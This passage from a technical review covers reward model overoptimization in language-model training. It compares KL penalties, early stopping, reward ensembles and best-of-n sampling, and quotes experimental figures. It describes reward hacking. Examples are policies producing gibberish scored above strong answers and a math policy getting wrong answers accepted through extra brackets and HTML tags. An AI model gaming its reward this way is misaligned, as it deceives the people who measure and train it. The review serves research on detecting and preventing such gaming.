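The main advantage of a gold reward model is its lower cost. The cost of human labelling had limited the human-judged curve of 2020 to a few points. In the crowd-worker study described below, 10,000 training comparisons cost $3,000, and judging a single model on 805 instructions cost $242. A gold model can score any number of outputs for only the cost of computation. Gao and colleagues could therefore vary the size of the proxy, its training data and the size of the policy, and follow best-of-n sampling up to n = 60,000. In about 700 GPU-hours, Coste and colleagues generated and scored 12.5 million answers (12,500 to each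 of 1,000 prompts), more than any team of labellers could have judged.

### Later versions

Gao and colleagues' labels contain no noise, because the gold model always picks the same response from a given pair. People often disagree, so Coste and colleagues flipped 25% of the labels at random in some of their experiments. Their gold model, a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on human comparisons, came from *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023), a simulator for research on learning from human feedback.

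Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, made the label noise depend on how close the two responses' gold scores are. When the scores are equal, the label is a coin flip. When they differ by 4 points, the label is wrong about 2% of the time. This noise changed 33.6% of their 300,000 labels, and it is probably closer to how people err than random flipping. They simulated optimization by selecting or reweighting responses from a fixed model, 8,192 for each of 128 prompts, and did not train any policies. They left tests with human preferences to future work.

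Direct preference optimization (DPO) has no separate reward model. It adjusts the policy itself so that preferred responses become likelier relative to rejected ones. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) studied overoptimization in DPO and two similar methods. They trained policies on human comparisons of Reddit summaries, then measured how often GPT-4 preferred a policy's summary to one that a person had written. Because humans supplied the labels but GPT-4 judged the results, a falling win rate could partly reflect GPT-4's disagreement with the labellers.

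In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) applied the design to creative writing. They trained their gold model on pairs of Reddit stories, treating the story with more votes as the better one. The model's preference matched the votes on 79% of held-out pairs.

| Study | Source of the true reward | Proxy reward models | Labels used for training |
|---|---|---|---|
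| Gao and colleagues | 6B reward model | 3M to 3B | 90,000, without noise |
| Coste and colleagues | 7B reward model | 7M to 1.3B | 46,000, with or without 25% flipped |
| Rafailov and colleagues | GPT-4 win rate | None | Human comparisons |
| Aouad and colleagues | 70B reward model | 0.6B to 4B | Up to 300,000, with or without noise |
| Raychev and colleagues | 32B reward model | 0.6B to 14B | About 21,800, from the gold model |

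### Flaws that the gold model and the proxy share

A gold model is itself a reward model, and a strong optimizer can game it. Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, trained a language model to produce meaningless text that a reward model would score highly. The reward model they attacked ranked first on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models, yet it scored at least 97.6% of the gibberish responses above GPT-5's answers to the same prompts. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) also describes successful attacks on large reward models, with 27, 70 and 340 billion parameters. The 70-billion-parameter model belongs to the same Llama-Nemotron family as Aouad and colleagues' gold model.

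These attacks optimized directly against the reward model they targeted. In the gold-model design, the policy trains only on the proxy, so it will find a weakness in the gold model mainly where the proxy shares it. Ordinary optimization may also miss the worst weaknesses. In the 2025 attack study, simply over-optimizing a policy against a reward model often produced good responses with minor quirks, such as too much formatting.

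The proxy can inherit a weakness from the gold model's labels. If the gold model overrates long answers, the proxy learns to favour them too, and the policy writes longer answers. Both scores then rise, and the experimenter sees no gaming. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their setup captures only the mismatch between the proxy and the labels, not the mismatch between the labels and what people want. Their example of the second mismatch is a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. Similarly, GPT-2 summarizers pleased hurried labellers by copying, and a gold model trained on those labels would have favoured copying too.

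A gold model's small, arbitrary preferences can also become part of the true reward. Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discretizing Reward Models*, found that leading reward models often score equally good answers differently, such as the names of two different winners at Wimbledon in 2019, and that policies can learn to exploit these differences. In Gao and colleagues' design, the gold model's slight preference for one of two equally good answers becomes a definite label. A policy that learns these arbitrary preferences then earns a higher gold reward without becoming more useful.

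Gold and proxy models may also share flaws if they start from similar pretrained networks. Gao and colleagues used GPT-3 models for both, and list correlation between reward models as a reason their results might not transfer. Coste and colleagues took their gold and proxy models from different families, as did Aouad and colleagues. Raychev and colleagues used Qwen3 models throughout, and their study gives some idea of how much a shared starting point can matter.

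Raychev and colleagues compared proxies that give a verdict immediately with proxies that reason first. According to the gold model, which also gives its verdict immediately, the immediate-verdict proxies produced better policies in seven of eight settings. A larger Qwen3 model then compared the best outputs from two of those settings and preferred the ones from immediate-verdict training in 17 of 40 comparisons in one and 25 of 40 in the other. On the usual Elo scale, the gold model's ratings would predict about 27 and 33 wins. The researchers call this check inconclusive, and the ratings themselves are uncertain, but the advantage was clearly smaller with the second judge. One possible explanation is that the gold model and the immediate-verdict proxies favor similar outputs. A judge from another model family, or a panel of readers, would have been a stronger test.

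A score for individual outputs also misses repetition across outputs. In one of the two settings, 94% of the best-rated policy's stories shared the same opening line. Anyone who read a few of them would notice, but the gold model scored each story against a competing one and never compared the policy's stories with each other.

Averaging hides rare failures in a similar way. Gao and colleagues scaled the gold reward to have a standard deviation of 1. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is a disaster, and the gold model correctly scores it 10 standard deviations below the rest. The average falls by 0.01, which the experimenter would not notice because chance variation in an average over 1,000 answers is about 0.03.

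### Checks against people

Some checks are very thin. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses an automated judge as the true reward in experiments with a deliberately biased proxy. Two of the researchers rated responses from 24 randomly chosen points in training, and the judge's scores differed from theirs by an average of 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1. This small difference is reassuring for typical outputs, but it is weak evidence of the judge's accuracy on the most heavily gamed ones, where an error would matter most.

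A reward model's absolute scores can be far from human ratings. In *CogEvol* (2026), which trains models to generate learning environments, the automated reward averaged 0.54 on 128 pages, while human ratings of the same pages averaged 0.25 on the same scale.

Dubois and colleagues ran the most informative comparison. They used the same training methods twice, once with crowd workers supplying the labels and judging the results, and once with simulated annotators doing both. The simulated annotators were 13 combinations of commercial language models and prompts, so this is indirect evidence about gold reward models. The table shows how often judges preferred each model's answers to those of an older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003.

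| Model | Simulated judges | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 79.0% | 69.8% |
| ChatGPT | 61.4% | 52.9% |
| Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty | 46.8% | 55.1% |
| Best-of-1024 sampling | 45.0% | 50.7% |
| Base policy | 36.7% | 44.3% |

Simulated annotators and people ranked the methods almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.98 (0.94 among the models that Dubois and colleagues trained themselves). Their scores differed by 6 to 9 points, with neither consistently higher. People rated the base policy, which is the same model in both columns, 7.6 points higher than simulated annotators did. The gains over the base policy were closer, with reinforcement learning gaining 10.1 points with simulated annotators and 10.8 with people.

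However, each of those gains was measured by judges of the same kind as the labellers. When crowd workers judged the policy trained on simulated labels, it won 43% of comparisons, against 44% for the base policy, so the 10-point gain disappeared. A policy can therefore gain gold reward without people noticing any improvement.

### Which conclusions carry over

The decline after heavy optimization is the gold reward model result that carries over best to human preference. When Dubois and colleagues increased optimization for their three strongest methods, using human labels and judges, win rates rose and then fell, as they had in Stiennon and colleagues' human-judged summaries. The simulated annotators showed the same pattern only because Dubois and colleagues built in disagreement by combining varied annotators and flipping 25% of the training labels.

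When a single GPT-4 prompt supplied both the labels and the judgments, there was no decline in the range they tested. Best-of-1024 also appeared much better than reinforcement learning, contrary to the human results. Yet the prompt agreed with human choices slightly more often than the mixed annotators did. Its judgments were much more consistent than people's, which probably made them easier for the proxy to learn. High agreement on individual comparisons is therefore weak evidence that a stand-in will show overoptimization where people would.

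Even with noise-free gold labels, Gao and colleagues saw the gold reward fall, but their proxies were smaller than Dubois and colleagues' and they pushed best-of-n much further. With human labellers, the decline might begin earlier, so a KL budget chosen at the peak of a noise-free gold curve could be too large.

The early, rising part of the curve has some support from human ratings. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, found a way to avoid collecting new judgments for each policy. They took summaries, translations and stories that several people had already rated, and simulated optimization by giving more weight to items with higher proxy scores. The change in the weighted average of the human ratings is the gain. For small amounts of optimization, it follows:

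gain ≈ A · √K + B · K

K is the KL divergence from the original weights. A measures how closely the proxy tracks human ratings, and a negative B means the gain is starting to level off. Gao and colleagues fitted a formula with the same two terms to best-of-n sampling, so the early shape of the gain does not depend on whether the judge is a network.

Choi and colleagues' human check went only up to a KL divergence of 0.10 nats, while even best-of-2 sampling corresponds to about 0.19 nats and Gao and colleagues went to about 10. The check also can't cover the strange text that strong optimization finds, because reweighting can't produce an output that nobody has rated. When Choi and colleagues trained a language model with DPO, they scored it with a reward model, and the gain was about half of what reweighting would give at the same KL divergence.

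Gold scores are most useful for comparing soft optimizers when the differences between methods are large and the same gold model judges all of them. A difference of a few points is weak evidence, because Dubois and colleagues' simulated and human judges disagreed about whether ChatGPT or the reinforcement-learning policy was better, and the two were only 2.2 points apart for the human judges. When a paper reports that a method eliminated overoptimization, it means that the gold reward stopped falling. The method's outputs may still have flaws that the gold model scores as improvements.

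## Does a KL penalty do better than stopping training early?

In the first direct test, in 2022, a KL penalty did no better than stopping an unpenalized run early. In an experiment published in 2026, the penalty did clearly better, even though every run stopped early. The two teams used different training algorithms, which may explain the different results. It is still unclear how a designer using either approach would know when to stop, because researchers have nearly always used the true reward to find the best stopping point.

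### The curve for reinforcement learning

Gao and colleagues trained their policies with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that changes the policy in small steps. They plotted the gold reward against d, the square root of the KL divergence from the base policy. The curve that fitted best was:

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

R is the gain in gold reward over the base policy. α and β are constants fitted to the data, so this β is not the penalty coefficient from earlier sections. Best-of-n sampling follows a slightly different curve.

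The slope of the curve is α − β − β log d, which reaches zero at:

d\* = exp(α/β − 1)

The peak therefore comes at a KL divergence of exp(2α/β − 2), where the gain is β · d\*. The gain then shrinks to zero at d = exp(α/β), which is about 2.7 times d\*. Beyond that point, the policy is worse than the base policy.

The shape of the curve around its peak does not depend on the constants. At c times the peak distance, the policy keeps a share c(1 − log c) of the peak gain. Without a penalty, the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to the steps. That makes it possible to work out what a badly timed stop would cost:

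| Training steps, relative to the peak | KL divergence, relative to the peak | Share of the peak gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 85% |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 95% |
| 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 1.4 | 2 | 92% |
| 2 | 4 | 61% |
| 2.7 | 7.4 | 0% |

Stopping at half the ideal number of steps loses 15% of the gain, while stopping at twice that number loses 39%, so a designer who is unsure where the peak lies should err toward stopping early. The formula can't hold very close to the base policy, where its slope is infinite. Gao and colleagues tried two versions without that flaw, but one extrapolated much worse and the other needed an extra constant.

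The curve also depends on the size of the proxy reward model. Gao and colleagues could use the same α for every size they tried, while β fell smoothly as the reward model grew. If α is 1, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from about 7 nats to about 20 and raises the gain there from 1.4 to 1.8. They attribute β mostly to the proxy's failures on outputs unlike its training data, so larger reward models probably fail less there. More training data also helped, but α and β changed less regularly with it.

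### The penalty experiment

None of those runs had a KL penalty. To test the penalty, Gao and colleagues trained a policy against a proxy reward model, each with 1.2 billion parameters, using a range of penalty coefficients. Whatever the coefficient, the gold reward depended only on the policy's KL divergence from the base policy. With a larger coefficient, the policy stopped moving away sooner, and its gold reward levelled off at about the value that an unpenalized run had at the same KL divergence. They therefore compare the penalty to early stopping.

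At the same KL divergence, a penalized run had a higher proxy reward than an unpenalized one. Theory predicts this, because the ideal KL-regularized policy has the highest proxy reward of any policy at its distance from the base policy. But the gold reward was no higher, so the extra proxy reward was all error. A designer who could see only the proxy would have thought the penalized policy was better. Because the penalty always widened the gap between the two rewards, Gao and colleagues left it out of their other experiments.

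Gao and colleagues had seen some evidence that this result could be particularly sensitive to training settings, and they mostly used PPO's defaults. PPO also discourages each update from moving the policy far from a recent version of itself, which indirectly slows its drift from the base policy. They did not know why this indirect limit seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty. Because their experiment compares PPO's own limit with that limit plus a penalty, it can't show what a penalty does for an algorithm that has no such limit.

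Even if the two methods reach the same gold reward, a penalized run that has levelled off can continue without harm, whereas someone has to stop an unpenalized run at the right step. But the designer has to choose the penalty coefficient in advance, which is also hard. In the 2020 summarization study, halving the coefficient increased the KL divergence fivefold.

### A fixed coefficient may not hold the policy in place

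The levelling-off that Gao and colleagues saw doesn't happen with every method. In DPO, which has no separate reward model, the KL coefficient is part of the loss. Rafailov and colleagues used DPO and two related losses to train models of three sizes, with seven coefficients each. Win rates rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. Gao and colleagues' curve fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, although a quadratic in its square root fitted about as well.

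With weak penalties, most of the 6.9-billion-parameter models did best after seeing a quarter of the training data. After that, the KL divergence kept growing and the win rate fell, so stopping early still mattered even with the penalty in place.

One of the three losses, IPO, did better. DPO's loss always falls as the policy widens the gap between preferred and rejected answers, while IPO's loss is lowest at a fixed gap and rises beyond it. Models trained with IPO generally stayed closer to the base policy at the same coefficient, and the largest models showed little or no overoptimization. The improvement seems to come from removing the incentive to keep widening the gap, much like the capped reward that Kolb proposed for quantilizers.

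### A test in which every run stopped early

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues ran a more direct test in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026). They trained policies from Qwen 2.5, a family of open language models, to follow instructions. GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, supplied the preferences for the reward model and judged the results. The researchers tuned the strength of each method separately for each model size and stopped every run early, based on its win rate during training. The table shows how often the judge preferred each policy's answers to reference answers.

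| Method | 0.5B policy | 1.5B policy | 3B policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
| No penalty | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| KL penalty with reference resets | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |
| Gradient regularization, no KL penalty | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

The KL penalty beat early stopping alone by 4 to 9 percentage points, and the smallest policy gained nothing without a penalty. The difference between the second and third rows suggests that a penalty does something early stopping doesn't.

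The training algorithm may account for the difference. Ackermann and colleagues used a version of group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which scores each answer against other answers to the same prompt. Their version makes one update per batch of answers and has no equivalent of PPO's limit on how far the policy moves, so the KL penalty may have restrained the policy as PPO's own limit did for Gao and colleagues. Neither team tested this. The comparison also slightly favours the penalty, because the researchers could pick the best of several penalty strengths, while the run without a penalty had no such setting to tune.

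#### Moving the anchor during training

Reference resets are a variation on the KL penalty. Every so many steps, the current policy becomes the new anchor, and the penalty then measures the distance from there. In theory this should be the same as a weaker penalty. One round of training to the optimum gives π₁ ∝ π₀ · exp(r/β), where β is the penalty coefficient again. A second round, anchored to π₁, gives:

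π₂ ∝ π₁ · exp(r/β) ∝ π₀ · exp(2r/β)

After i rounds, the policy is the same as one produced by a single run with coefficient β/i. Ackermann and colleagues compared resets with a tuned, fixed KL penalty on Reddit summaries, using an 8-billion-parameter reward model as the gold reward model. The table shows win rates against human-written summaries. Pythia is another family of open models.

| Method | Pythia 1B | Pythia 2.8B | Qwen 0.5B | Qwen 1.5B |
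|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed KL penalty | 62.2% | 68.5% | 54.1% | 82.5% |
| KL penalty with resets | 78.1% | 76.4% | 70.2% | 82.0% |

Resets helped by 8 to 16 points in three of the four cases. For Pythia 1B, Ackermann and colleagues plotted the gold reward against the KL divergence for many fixed coefficients, and no fixed coefficient matched the run with resets. The gold reward therefore depended on how the policy reached a given KL divergence as well as on the divergence itself, which contradicts what Gao and colleagues found with PPO.

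Ackermann and colleagues think resets work because each round of training continues after the reward has stopped rising. The policy then settles into a flatter region, where small changes to its parameters have little effect on the reward. They found that the proxy reward model's errors on the policy's outputs shrank at the same time. They think a sharp peak in the proxy reward is often an error, because the true reward should not change abruptly between similar answers.

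Gradient regularization steers training directly toward flat regions by subtracting a term for the size of the gradient from the training objective. It did better than the KL penalty at all three sizes in the first of these tables. Nothing in it keeps the policy near the base policy, so it isn't soft optimization. The theory also assumes continuous actions, but text is discrete. Ackermann and colleagues warn that the method could favour a flat region in which the proxy is wrong.

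Their experiments on school mathematics problems show that a KL penalty can prevent gaming but can also lower accuracy. When a small language model judged the answers, the unpenalized 1.5-billion-parameter policy learned to get wrong answers accepted by adding extra brackets and HTML tags. At the end of training, its true accuracy was 1.9%, compared with 37.5% for the base policy and 55.5% with a KL penalty. Stopping sooner might have closed part of the gap, since a smaller unpenalized policy's accuracy peaked early. When a program checked the answers instead, the penalty reduced the 0.5-billion-parameter policy's accuracy from 52.1% to 44.2% and made almost no difference to the larger policy's.

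### Limits on part of the reward or some of the outputs

Early stopping applies to everything the policy has learned, at a single moment. A penalty or constraint can be more selective.

*Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues, 2023) studies proxies that add up several reward models, each for a different aspect of quality. Each component is useful only up to some threshold, and these thresholds shift when the components are correlated. If a politeness score stops being useful long before an accuracy score, any single stopping time will be too late for one or too early for the other. Moskovitz and colleagues therefore constrain the policy so that no component goes past its threshold, adjusting the weight on each component during training. They report that this improves performance on their evaluation.

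With only one reward model, the advantage mostly disappears. Among policies with a given average proxy reward, a KL-regularized policy has the lowest KL divergence from the base policy. Holding the proxy reward at a threshold while staying as close as possible to the base policy therefore amounts to setting the KL coefficient automatically.

#### Several reward models that have to agree

Coste and colleagues combined a KL penalty with an ensemble of five reward models, trained on the same data with different random seeds. They tried two cautious ways of turning the five scores into one reward. Worst-case optimization takes the lowest score. Uncertainty-weighted optimization takes the average and subtracts a multiple of the variance, which lowers the reward for answers the models disagree on.

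In one experiment, a policy with 1.4 billion parameters was trained for 3,000 PPO steps against proxy reward models, which had been trained on comparisons with 25% of the labels flipped. With a single reward model, a KL coefficient of 0.2 was needed to eliminate overoptimization, and it reduced performance significantly. With either cautious ensemble of five reward models, a coefficient of 0.01 was enough and caused no noticeable loss of performance. Without a KL penalty, the ensembles reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it. Five models trained on the same labels probably share some errors, and a policy that drifts far enough can find outputs that all five overrate.

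The ensemble improves the proxy, which changes the curve, while the penalty sets how far along the curve the policy goes. Early stopping might have controlled that distance as well as the small penalty did, but Coste and colleagues did not include it as a separate arm. They also chose each method's coefficient for their main comparison by its final gold reward.

#### Penalizing only the suspicious images

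He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, applied a similar idea to image generators. They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, an open model, with GRPO on two proxy rewards. One measures whether requested text appears correctly, and the other measures whether the image contains the right objects in the right arrangement. Without a penalty, the model's images scored well on these rewards but were noisy, with blurred backgrounds.

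GARDO penalizes only about 10% of the images in each batch, those that the proxy ranks much higher than two other reward models do, since a large gap suggests that the proxy is wrong. It also resets the anchor during training and gives extra weight to good images that differ from the rest of their group. The table gives the proxy reward and the score from HPSv3, a model of human image preferences that was not used in training. None of the training runs used a normalization step that made the gaming worse.

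| Method | Text: proxy | Text: HPSv3 | Objects: proxy | Objects: HPSv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.58 | 9.70 | 0.63 | 9.70 |
| No penalty | 0.92 | 8.32 | 0.94 | 6.91 |
| KL penalty on every image | 0.86 | 9.89 | 0.81 | 10.17 |
| GARDO without the diversity term | 0.91 | 9.22 | 0.95 | 8.61 |
| GARDO | 0.92 | 9.75 | 0.95 | 9.27 |

The selective penalty and resets alone recovered a little over 60% of the quality that the unpenalized model lost, at the same proxy reward. The diversity term recovered more, but it is unrelated to staying close to a base policy. The ordinary penalty gave the best HPSv3 scores on both tasks but the lowest proxy rewards, so the choice depends on how much the designer values correct text or object counts.

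He and colleagues report several other quality measures, but two of them, Aesthetic and ImageReward, are the models used to choose which images to penalize, so good scores on those two are weaker evidence. The table also compares models trained for the same number of steps. It has no row for an unpenalized model stopped when its text score reached 0.86, which would show whether the ordinary penalty did more than slow training down.

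A uniform penalty can also limit how well a model learns skills that the proxy measures correctly. He et al. trained models to draw one to nine objects, then asked them to draw ten. The base model almost never succeeded. A model trained with a KL coefficient of 0.04 succeeded 9% of the time, compared with 28% for a model trained without the penalty and 38% for one trained with GARDO.

### Stopping at the right moment without the true reward

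Most of these studies used the gold reward, or a judge in its place, to decide when to stop training or how strong to make the penalty. Moskovitz and colleagues' method needs a threshold for each reward model. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) re-ran the method with a single reward model. It set the threshold by training several policies without a penalty, plotting their proxy rewards against the gold reward, and taking the most conservative of the points where overoptimization began. Moskovitz and colleagues also have a version that searches for the thresholds during a single run, but any such search needs a score for comparing them.

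Ordinary training statistics are little help in predicting a model's win rate. Among models of the same size, Rafailov and colleagues found no discernible relationship between win rate and either training loss or accuracy at telling preferred answers from rejected ones.

The size of the gradient is more promising. In Ackermann and colleagues' mathematics experiment, it rose when the policy began to fool the judge, and a designer can measure it without access to the true reward. However, they observed this in only one setting, and the gradient would give no warning in a region where the proxy is flat but wrong.

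A designer could also find the KL divergence at which a small policy performs best, then stop training a larger policy at the same divergence. People would then need to judge only the small policy's outputs. With the same reward model, Gao and colleagues' policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their highest gold reward at almost the same KL divergence. The evidence is limited to these two policy sizes, and none of these studies tested the procedure.

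#### A budget set by the amount of data

Aouad and colleagues derive a KL budget from the number of human comparisons behind the reward model. Their model treats the true rewards of possible responses as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats, no policy can gain more than:

gain ≤ σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here p is the fraction of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The limit has two parts. First, a policy that moves K nats from the base policy can raise its average reward by at most σ√(2K), however good its information. Second, M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to any one prompt. The data contain no information about the rest, so the policy can do no better than choosing the best of about 2pM random draws.

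Once the KL budget K exceeds log(1 + 2pM), where M is the number of comparisons, raising it further can't help and may lead to overoptimization. If every response were relevant to every prompt (p = 1), 600 comparisons would support a budget of about 7.1 nats and 300,000 would support about 13.3. If p were 0.01, the budgets would be about 2.6 and 8.7 nats. Doubling the data adds only about 0.7 nats.

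Aouad and colleagues tested how the best achievable gain grows with the data. They trained proxy reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, used each one to select among up to 8,192 responses, and recorded the highest gold reward. For their smallest proxy, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80.3% for the square root of M and 57.1% for M itself. But log M explained 99.0%, and the test could distinguish it from the square root of log M only for the two larger proxies.

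This supports the law's prediction of how much a designer can gain, but it is less helpful for choosing when to stop. The main test used the gold reward to find the peak and measured its height, not the KL divergence at which it occurred. Selecting among 8,192 responses also corresponds to only about 8 nats, well short of the budget that 300,000 comparisons would support if p were 1, and nobody knows p for a real dataset. Reinforcement learning also uses far more KL divergence than selection does for the same gain, so a budget in nats for one does not apply to the other.

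#### Fresh comparisons during training

Collecting new human comparisons as the policy changes makes the exact stopping point less important. Gao and colleagues worked out what their curve implies if a designer trains in k rounds, with a new reward model for each. They assume that α and β stay the same and that the distances add up. The gain over a total distance d then becomes:

R(d) = d(α − β log d + β log k)

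The extra term, βd log k, grows with the distance, so it helps most where a single round would have gone too far. With two rounds, the peak is twice as far from the base policy and twice as high. A policy trained for twice the ideal number of steps for one round would keep 61% of the peak gain with one round, but would be exactly at the new peak with two. Gao and colleagues did not test this, and they expect it to break down when the rounds become very short. Using several rounds also requires people to judge the policy's outputs in each one, so the designer still relies on human judgment to decide how far the policy can safely go.

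## How well does best-of-n sampling work as a quantilizer for language models?

Best-of-n sampling is a good practical substitute for a quantilizer. It has the same density-ratio cap as a quantilizer with q = 1/n and stays closer to the base policy in KL divergence. In experiments with weak proxies, its true reward rises and then slowly falls as n grows. Softer versions from 2025 avoid much of that fall, but their tests mostly compared them with best-of-n at too large an n, and none chose n to limit harm.

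### The same cap with less divergence

Best-of-n sampling draws n outputs from the base policy π₀ and returns one of them. It can return a particular output x only if x is among the draws, which has probability at most n · π₀(x). So whatever rule picks the winner, no output can become more than n times as likely as it is under the base policy, which is exactly the cap for a quantilizer with q = 1/n.

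The two methods differ in how they raise probabilities below the cap. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) gives the probability of each output under best-of-n when no two outputs have the same score:

πₙ(x) = n · u(x)^(n−1) · π₀(x)

Here u(x) is the share of the base policy's outputs that score no higher than x. Best-of-n sampling makes an output n times likelier only at the very top, and the factor shrinks smoothly for lower-scoring outputs. A quantilizer instead multiplies the probability of every output in the top 1/n by n and drops the rest.

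The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that factor. For the quantilizer the factor is always 1/q, so the divergence is log(1/q). For best-of-n, the average of log u over the selected outputs is −1/n, which gives:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

The table works this out for n = 16.

| | Best-of-16 | Quantilizer, q = 1/16 |
|---|---|---|
| Most that any output's probability can grow | 16 times | 16 times |
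| KL divergence from the base policy | 1.84 nats | 2.77 nats |
| Average percentile of the output | 94.1 | 96.9 |
| Outputs from the base policy's top sixteenth | 64% | 100% |
| Rate of a top-scoring hack with a 1% base rate | 14.9% | 16% |

Best-of-n uses KL divergence very efficiently. Best-of-16 reaches an average percentile of 94.1 with a KL divergence of 1.84 nats, and no policy can reach that percentile with less than 1.83. A KL-regularized policy achieves this minimum if its reward is the output's percentile instead of its score. Aouad and colleagues found that the same scaling law fitted both best-of-n and the kind of reweighting that a KL penalty produces.

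A quantilizer with q = 2/17 has the same average percentile as best-of-16 but a lower density-ratio cap. No output becomes more than 8.5 times as likely, and the hack in the table occurs 8.5% of the time instead of 14.9%. A true quantilizer is therefore the better choice for a designer who worries more about rare disasters than about average drift. It can be approximated by drawing a large batch and picking at random from its top fraction q, though this requires more samples.

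The KL formula gives an upper bound on the divergence when outputs can tie, as *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) points out. For example, if the base policy always gave the same answer, the divergence would be zero for any n.

### How true reward changes with n

Gao and colleagues fitted a curve for best-of-n that differs slightly from their curve for reinforcement learning. With d again the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in gold reward is:

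R(d) = d(α − βd)

α and β are fitted constants, with different values from those for reinforcement learning. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β), and returns to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats of KL divergence. The formula then predicted gold rewards well up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats. This is stronger evidence than most in this field, which comes from curves fitted after the fact. The same kind of formula did not fit the proxy reward.

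The curve implies that a designer can overshoot the best n by a wide margin at little cost, because the KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of n. Suppose α is four times β, so that the peak comes at 4 nats, or n of about 150:

| n | KL divergence | Share of the peak gain |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 1.8 nats | 89% |
| 150 | 4.0 nats | 100% |
| 1,500 | 6.3 nats | 93% |
| 15,000 | 8.6 nats | 78% |

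Using ten times the ideal number of samples loses 7% of the gain, much less than a reinforcement-learning run loses by continuing for twice the ideal number of steps. But going from 150 to 1,500 samples can make a rare hack ten times as frequent while barely changing the average gold reward.

For a single prompt, the gold reward can fluctuate as n grows. Gao and colleagues give the example of a riddle that asks what is full of holes but still holds water. With a small proxy reward model, best-of-10 chose the correct answer, a sponge, while best-of-100 chose a tornado and best-of-30,000 chose a pothole. The gold model also scored the pothole above the sponge, at 0.55 versus 0.48.

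### Choosing at random among the samples

*Soft Best-of-n Sampling* describes a method that draws n outputs and picks one at random, with probability proportional to exp(r/λ), where r is the proxy reward and λ a temperature. At a temperature near zero, this is ordinary best-of-n, and at a very high temperature it samples from the base policy. As n grows with λ fixed, it approaches the KL-regularized policy with coefficient λ. The paper focuses on theoretical guarantees and illustrates them with a toy base policy that has three possible outputs. There, ordinary best-of-n stayed visibly short of the best trade-off between reward and KL divergence until n reached about 50, while the soft version could come close for every n.

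The temperature also lowers the cap. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, derive a limit on the KL divergence, and their proof also limits how much likelier any one output can become:

cap = n / (1 + (n − 1) · exp(−R/λ))

R is the difference between the highest and lowest possible proxy rewards. With n = 16 and a temperature of R/2, soft best-of-n can make an output at most 5.3 times as likely as under the base model, compared with 16 times for ordinary best-of-16. A hack with a 1% base rate that outscores all honest outputs by R would occur about 5% of the time. Ordinary best-of-5 would hack about as often with less than a third of the samples. Soft best-of-n therefore makes sense as a safeguard mainly when the scores, and not just their order, contain useful information.

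#### Finding the point where true reward peaks

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, study the peak in true reward directly. They define the hacking threshold as the setting beyond which the true reward falls while the proxy reward keeps rising. They also propose best-of-Poisson, which sets the number of samples to one plus a Poisson variable with mean μ. Its cap equals the average number of samples, μ + 1. Its KL divergence is within 0.007 nats of the lowest possible at the same average percentile.

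HedgeTune needs a set of outputs from the base policy, each with a proxy reward and a true reward. It converts the proxy rewards to percentiles, calculates how each n, μ or temperature would reweight the outputs, and finds the setting at which the average true reward stops rising. The designer does this once, without having to sample and judge new outputs for every setting.

HedgeTune relies on a theorem that the average true reward is either monotone in the setting it tunes or changes direction exactly once. Khalaf and colleagues state this for any bounded true reward, but there are counterexamples. Suppose the true reward is 1 for outputs between the 50th and 90th percentiles of the proxy and for the top 0.1%, and 0 otherwise. Under best-of-n, it averages 0.40 at n = 1, 0.61 at n = 3, 0.05 at n = 50 and 0.99 at n = 5,000, so it changes direction twice. The theorem needs a further condition,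 for example that the true reward changes direction at most once as the proxy percentile rises. Without it, HedgeTune could settle on the wrong peak.

Khalaf and colleagues ran two tests. In the first, a small language model wrote 60,000 responses to one prompt, and they built a proxy that matched the true reward except among the responses it scored highest, where the two moved in opposite directions. When the mismatch covered only the top 5%, soft best-of-n at its best temperature gave 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n once n reached about 50.

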